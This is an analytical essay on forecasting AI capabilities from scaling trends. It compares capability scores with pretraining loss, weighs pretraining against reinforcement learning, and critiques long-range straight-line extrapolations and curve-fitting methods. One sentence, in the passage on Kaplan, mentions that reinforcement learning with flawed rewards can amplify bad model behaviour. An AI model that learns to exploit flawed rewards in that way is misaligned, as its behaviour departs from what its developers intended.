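Capability has risen steeply on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The table lists these scores alongside pretraining loss, using figures Anthropic published on December 4, 2026.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
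| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the companies mean little.

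These results rule out a ceiling on capability at 72B. If Erdil's estimate is roughly right, GPT-4o was well above that size, and the larger GPT-4.5 outperformed it. Fable 5.2 has a larger base model than Opus 5.5, with lower loss and a slightly higher score. But the companies also changed their data and methods between releases, so none of these gains can be attributed to size alone, and they don't show whether increasing size still helps as much as it used to.

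Much of the rest comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 154 on that index in November 2025, but a single score can't show how much of the improvement came from better pretraining and how much from better reinforcement learning.

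For this reason Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, doubts that loss would work as a limit on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. A limit would also push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify bad behaviour when the rewards have flaws.

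Compute figures also suggest that recent gains did not come mainly from size. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is only about 13 times the compute for Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations if it read all 18 trillion tokens. Using 13 times the compute to increase size and data equally would produce a model with about 260 billion active parameters. On a straight line with a slope of 0.03, that would raise the decay rate by only 4%. Kaplan attributes recent progress mainly to better algorithms.

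The best attempt to separate these influences uses open models, whose loss anyone can measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models from their base models' loss and their release dates. The models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) would therefore have happened even if models had not become better at predicting text.

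Size could account for at most the other half in this sample, and some of that half comes from better data and pretraining methods. Ivanov got the same result when measuring loss on code, web text and a mixture of other sources, which weakens Ord's objection to the code test. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

This kind of accounting assumes that the two stages of training contribute independently, but they may interact. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would perform after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster during it. They found the same pattern in a 1B language model trained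 on mathematical text. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends on model size and pretraining data.

The chess models also suggest that pretraining and reinforcement learning may affect the failure decay rate differently. Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Extra pretraining could still raise that share. The decay rate depends on the hard cases that take many attempts, so if language models behave the same way, reinforcement learning could make them much more useful while leaving the bend almost unchanged.

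## How wrong would a forecast be if the bend is real?

If gains from size do shrink in the largest models, a straight-line forecast would overestimate the next larger model's score by only 2% or 3%. But the same bend could make the forecast underestimate the size needed to reach a distant target score by a factor of 10¹⁵. The lines are so shallow that a small difference in score means an enormous difference in size.

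### The study's forecast

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Test*, extended the straight line for each task and read off the size at which the failure decay rate reaches 3, the threshold for the Autonomous Level. To turn sizes into dates, they assumed that the largest trainable model in early 2025 had 1 trillion parameters and that this size would double every 18 months, the rate of chip improvement under Moore's Law. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size takes about five years.

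| Task | Size needed | Doublings from 1 trillion | Years at 18 months each | Years in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law, coding | 10¹⁸ | 19.9 | 30 | 30 |
| Knowledge questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10²¹ | 29.9 | 45 | 40 |
| General English web text | 10²⁶ | 46.5 | 70 | 70 |

The arithmetic is correct except in the middle row, where models would reach only about 10²⁰ parameters in 40 years. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

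Zhan and colleagues also estimated the cost of holding the largest model in memory. That would take 5 × 10¹⁵ Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which implies four bytes per parameter. At $30,000 a chip, the total is $1.5 × 10²⁰, about 4 × 10⁷ times Apple's market value of $3.7 trillion in February 2025. The paper's abstract page gives a different multiple, but 4 × 10⁷ follows from these figures. Two bytes per parameter would halve the cost, to about 2 × 10⁷ times Apple's market value.

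Training a model takes far more compute than loading it. A model twice the size, trained on twice the text, needs four times the compute. If compute doubled every 18 months, model size could double only every three years, and the estimates would become 60, 90 and 140 years.

However, developers have outpaced Moore's Law by spending more. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, enough to double both model size and training text annually. At that rate, models would reach 10¹⁸ parameters in 20 years and 10²⁶ in 47. The trend can't plausibly last 47 years, though, because compute would have to grow by a factor of 10²⁸.

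### How a small change in slope moves the target

On logarithmic axes, the distance to a target score is the remaining rise in the score divided by the slope of the line. For general text, the original line reaches the target score of 3 at 10²⁶ parameters, which is 15.1 factors of ten above 72B. If the slope beyond 72B is 10% lower, the distance grows to 15.1/0.9, or 16.8 factors of ten, and the line reaches the target at about 10^27.7 parameters. If the slope is half as steep, the distance doubles and the line reaches the target at about 10⁴¹. These results don't depend on the model's score at 72B, as long as the original line starts from that score and reaches 3 at 10²⁶.

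| Slope beyond 72B | Mathematics, law, coding | Knowledge and specialist writing | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 10¹⁸ (30 years) | 10²¹ (45 years) | 10²⁶ (70 years) |
| 10% lower | 10^18.8 (34 years) | 10^22.1 (50 years) | 10^27.7 (78 years) |
| Half | 10^25.1 (65 years) | 10^31.1 (95 years) | 10^41.1 (145 years) |
| Falls to zero before the rate reaches 3 | Never | Never | Never |

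Results from seven models can't rule out the smaller of these changes. If the slope had already dropped by 10% at 14B, the 72B model would be only about 0.5% below the line on a task with a slope of 0.03. That gap is too small to detect in the published points, but a 10% drop multiplies the model size needed for general text by almost 50.

The slope beyond 72B affects the forecast much more than the 72B model's existing shortfall does. Suppose the 72B model is 2.4% below the line, as in the earlier hypothetical task, but larger models return to the full slope of 0.03. Closing that gap takes 2.3 times as many parameters, which delays the forecast date by less than two years.

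If the slope keeps falling, even a gentle decline can put the target out of reach. Suppose the slope falls by 7% with every tenfold increase in size. However large the model becomes, the decay rate can then rise no more than it would over 1/0.07, or 14.3, tenfold increases at the starting slope. Reaching the target on general text would take 15.1, so the decay rate would level off just under 3. Across the whole Qwen2.5 range, from 0.5B to 72B, this decline would lower the slope by only about 15%.

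A fixed dataset could also stop the rise. If the decay rate follows reducible loss, the corrected loss formula implies that adding parameters without training on more than 18 trillion tokens can raise the rate at most about 14% above its 72B value on a task with a slope of 0.03. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters would need 2.5 × 10²⁰ tokens, about 14 million times as many, to keep the 72B model's ratio of tokens to parameters. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models need more data and that training them on limited data would take a breakthrough.

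They present their forecast as evidence that scaling current technology is hopelessly expensive. Yet the forecast assumes the optimistic reading of the bend, in which better training returns large models to the trend line. If the bend continues, their case against relying on scale is stronger, but the sizes they forecast are far too small and the dates far too early.

### Predicting a score is safer than predicting a size

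The same uncertainty causes much smaller errors when a forecaster predicts the score of a model of known size. The next table assumes a decay rate of 1.5 on general text at 72B and compares the study's slope with half that slope.

| Model size | Straight line | Half the slope | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 trillion | 1.58 | 1.54 | 2.6% |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.08 | 1.77 | 18% |
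| 10²⁶ | 3.00 | 2.12 | 41% |

At 1 trillion parameters, the straight line is only slightly too high, but it overstates the gain over the 72B model by a factor of two. That matters to a developer deciding whether the larger model is worth its cost. At 10²⁶ parameters, the line also predicts the wrong level, since a rate of 2.12 would put the model near the bottom of the Capable Level.

### Forecasts by size and forecasts by date

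A forecast by size predicts what a model with a certain number of parameters will do, while a forecast by date predicts what the best systems will do in a certain year, however developers build them. Although the study gives dates, its forecasts are by size. Each date is the year in which hardware could support a model of the required size, and the study assumes that a model of a given size will perform no better in 2095 than the Qwen2.5 line implied in 2025.

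Forethought draws a similar distinction, describing AI progress as impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used. It cites Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together with the fourfold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to increasing compute twelvefold each year, and algorithms contribute about 40% of the gain. Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at the start without changing how steeply that requirement rises.

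The bend affects a forecast by date only to the extent that progress comes from size. In Ivanov's comparison of open models, at most 6.4 of the 13.3 points gained each year on a capability index came from better text prediction. If all 6.4 came from size and a bend halved them, models would still gain 10.1 points a year, and a level expected in five years would take about six and a half. This assumes that the index slows as much as the decay rate does, which it may not.

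The two kinds of forecast can be far apart in mathematics. The study's straight-line forecast puts the Autonomous Level around 2055. But Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a test of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of that year.

This success is compatible with the 30-year estimate, because the failure decay rate measures how well a model follows a particular human solution. Reasoning models and coding agents don't have to predict how someone else would have written the solution. A reasoning model can work at length, abandon a bad approach and check its answer, and a coding agent can run its program and fix the errors. But anyone who took 30 years as the wait for AI that could do difficult mathematics or programming on its own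 would have been proved badly wrong in less than two years.

### Have people expected too much or too little?

The bend could lead forecasters to overestimate AI progress, but most recent forecasts have underestimated it. Todd compared these forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

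In his own March 2025 article, Todd made the same kind of mistake as the experts. He correctly expected four sources of progress to keep working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing while a model answers, and better software for running agents. But his figures for the end of 2026, assuming the trend continued, were too low.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress, with what happened in its first year. Progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75% with more data. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They also expect growth in training compute to slow, which would matter more if a large part of progress comes from increasing model size.

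All of these are forecasts by date, so they don't test whether gains from size follow a straight line. The gains from size could be shrinking while reinforcement learning and better software more than make up for it. A forecaster who overestimated the gains from size and underestimated those from better methods might still get the date right, but would misjudge what would happen if developers stopped finding better methods.

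### How far have extrapolations worked?

Forecasts of benchmark scores from smaller models have a mixed record, and the successful ones mostly cover short distances. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They described accuracy Q on each of 12 benchmarks as a function of training compute C:

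−log Q = A/C^α

Each time the right-hand side of the formula halves, accuracy rises to the square root of its previous value, for example from 50% to 71% and then to 84%. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first adjusted so that guessing counted as zero. The formula was then fitted to the smaller training runs and used to predict accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, although it reached 5.6 points on GSM8K.

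That is a good result, but over a small range of model sizes. Krajewski and colleagues kept tokens per parameter at 20 in this test, so 6.7 times the compute made the model only about 2.6 times larger. They mention a longer-range forecast by OpenAI, which successfully predicted GPT-4's results on the HumanEval programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Even that forecast spans only three factors of ten in compute, while the study's forecast for general text spans 15 factors of ten in size.

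Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto extrapolated further by using many model families at once. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), they collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families. Three summary measures of ability captured about 97% of the variation. The researchers used 47 weaker models to fit S-shaped curves that predicted scores on harder tasks from these measures, then tested the curves on 30 stronger models. They also published predictions in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

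Predicting directly from training compute was much less accurate than predicting from the ability measures. For the stronger models, the typical error on unscrambling words was about 11 percentage points using compute and 6 using the ability measures. On multiplying two-digit numbers, it was about 35 points using compute and 10 using the ability measures. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to model families that get very different results from the same compute.

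The bend is still a problem for their method, because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster has to predict them from the model's compute or size, usually with a straight line within one family. Ruan and colleagues found that these lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9, but a straight line fitted to the earlier hypothetical task would also easily exceed 0.9, despite the severe slowdown. They also warn that most open families have only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions.

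In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a less encouraging result when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse.

Apparently minor choices in experimental setup could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one set of models followed a clean trend while another improved and then declined, even though researchers trained both on the same collection of web text. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to confirm that a trend exists in their own setting before extending it, and they accept that better methods may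 make such trends more reliable.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict partly because it depends on how much probability a model gives to a few specific wrong options, and that amount fluctuates as models grow. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into an accuracy score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely.

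The failure decay rate also depends on wrong answers, but averaging over thousands of positions should smooth out much of the fluctuation. Nobody has shown that the rate extrapolates as reliably as loss, even over the distances that Krajewski and colleagues tested.

### Would a curve predict better than a line?

If the points bend, fitting a curve seems the obvious solution. The broken power law that Caballero and colleagues proposed is designed for this. With one break, and with decay rate Y as a function of model size N, it is

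Y = a + b × N^(−c₀) × [1 + (N/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

The break is at size d. For models much smaller than d, the square bracket is close to 1, so Y − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. For models much larger than d, the bracket adds a factor of about (N/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f controls how gradual the change is, and a is a fixed offset. The earlier hypothetical task, whose slope halves from 0.03 to 0.015 after 14B, corresponds to a = 0, c₀ = −0.03, c₁ = 0.015 and d = 14B, with f close to zero.

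The extra flexibility of a broken power law doesn't always help. Krajewski and colleagues fitted one to the same training runs as their simpler formula. Its average error on the larger runs was 2.5 percentage points, slightly worse than the simpler formula's 2.0, and each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. The broken power law was much better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with an error of 0.4 points against 2.6, but worse on GSM8K, with 8.1 points against 5.6.

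Qwen2.5 models below the break can't help estimate the slope above it, so if the break is at 14B, the new slope has to be estimated from three models. If they gave a slope of 0.015 and each decay rate had an independent error of 1%, a range of two standard errors either way would run from about zero to just over 0.03. The data would then be consistent with both a plateau and no bend.

A parabola on logarithmic axes needs only one more constant than a straight line, but its predictions become useless far beyond the measured sizes. With the same 1% errors in all seven models, changing the curvature by one standard error changes the predicted score by about 4% at 1 trillion parameters. At 10²⁶ parameters, the same change multiplies or divides the prediction by nine.

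*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, November 2026) analyses the error due to limited model size as a sum of three power laws with different exponents. If all three terms add to the error, the faster-shrinking ones become negligible as models grow, and the slowest accounts for most of the error that remains. The curve therefore bends towards a shallower line, even without a shortage of data. Such a bend would be normal for models of finite size, and it would lead to a lower slope instead of a ceiling.

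Zhao and Ren also explain why fitting several power laws to a narrow range of sizes works so badly. The components look almost identical over that range, so a little noise can produce very different estimates of each. For example, a hypothetical error could be the average of two power laws, with exponents of −0.25 and −0.35, that are equal at about 6B parameters. Between 0.5B and 72B, this error would differ from a single power law with an exponent of −0.30 by less than 1%. At 10²⁶ parameters, it would be 3.3 times as large as the single power law predicts.

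To fix this, they work with the differences between successive measurements, which removes the irreducible loss and gives the fitting program a stable starting point. Their average error with this method was 5.9% on held-out results from the Pythia family and 10.2% on a version of the family trained on deduplicated text. This accuracy may be useful for planning a training run, but it would be too low to show whether a model was 2% below a line.

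Even a short extrapolation can depend on a single model. The threshold predicted in *Feedback That Backfires*, for example, ranged from 20B to 79B for this reason. The fit used six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the line explained 64% of the variation among them. That prediction went 1.3 orders of magnitude beyond a measured range of 1.1. The study's forecast for general text goes 15.1 orders of magnitude beyond a range of 2.2, so it depends much more on each model's score.

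### Making a more reliable forecast

The simplest improvement is to hold out the largest models. Researchers could fit a line to the Qwen2.5 models up to 14B and test how well it predicts the 32B and 72B scores. They should compare the error with the predicted gain, not with the score itself. In the hypothetical task, the line misses the 72B score by 2.4%, but it predicted a gain of only 5% between 14B and 72B, so about half of that gain did not occur.

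Forecasters should also fit several shapes with few constants each, such as a straight line, a line with a lower slope at the largest sizes and a curve that approaches a maximum. They can then discard any shape that predicts the held-out models badly. The forecast is fairly safe where the remaining shapes agree. The data can't support a prediction beyond the size at which these shapes start to disagree by more than the gain forecasters care about. For Qwen2.5, that size is probably not much above 1 trillion parameters.

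A forecast should come with a range, even if the forecaster is confident that the line is straight. Suppose again that the general-text rate is 1.5 at 72B and that each of the seven rates has an independent error of 1%. Two standard errors either way in the slope then put the Autonomous Level between about 10²³ and 10³¹ parameters, or 55 to 95 years away on the study's assumptions. Allowing for a bend would raise the upper end.

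Forecasts by date are easier to update if they give separate rates of progress for model size, training text and training methods. If the next large model scores below the trend line, the forecaster can lower the contribution from size and keep the other estimates. If a better training method raises scores at every size, the forecaster can move the date earlier without changing the estimated slope.
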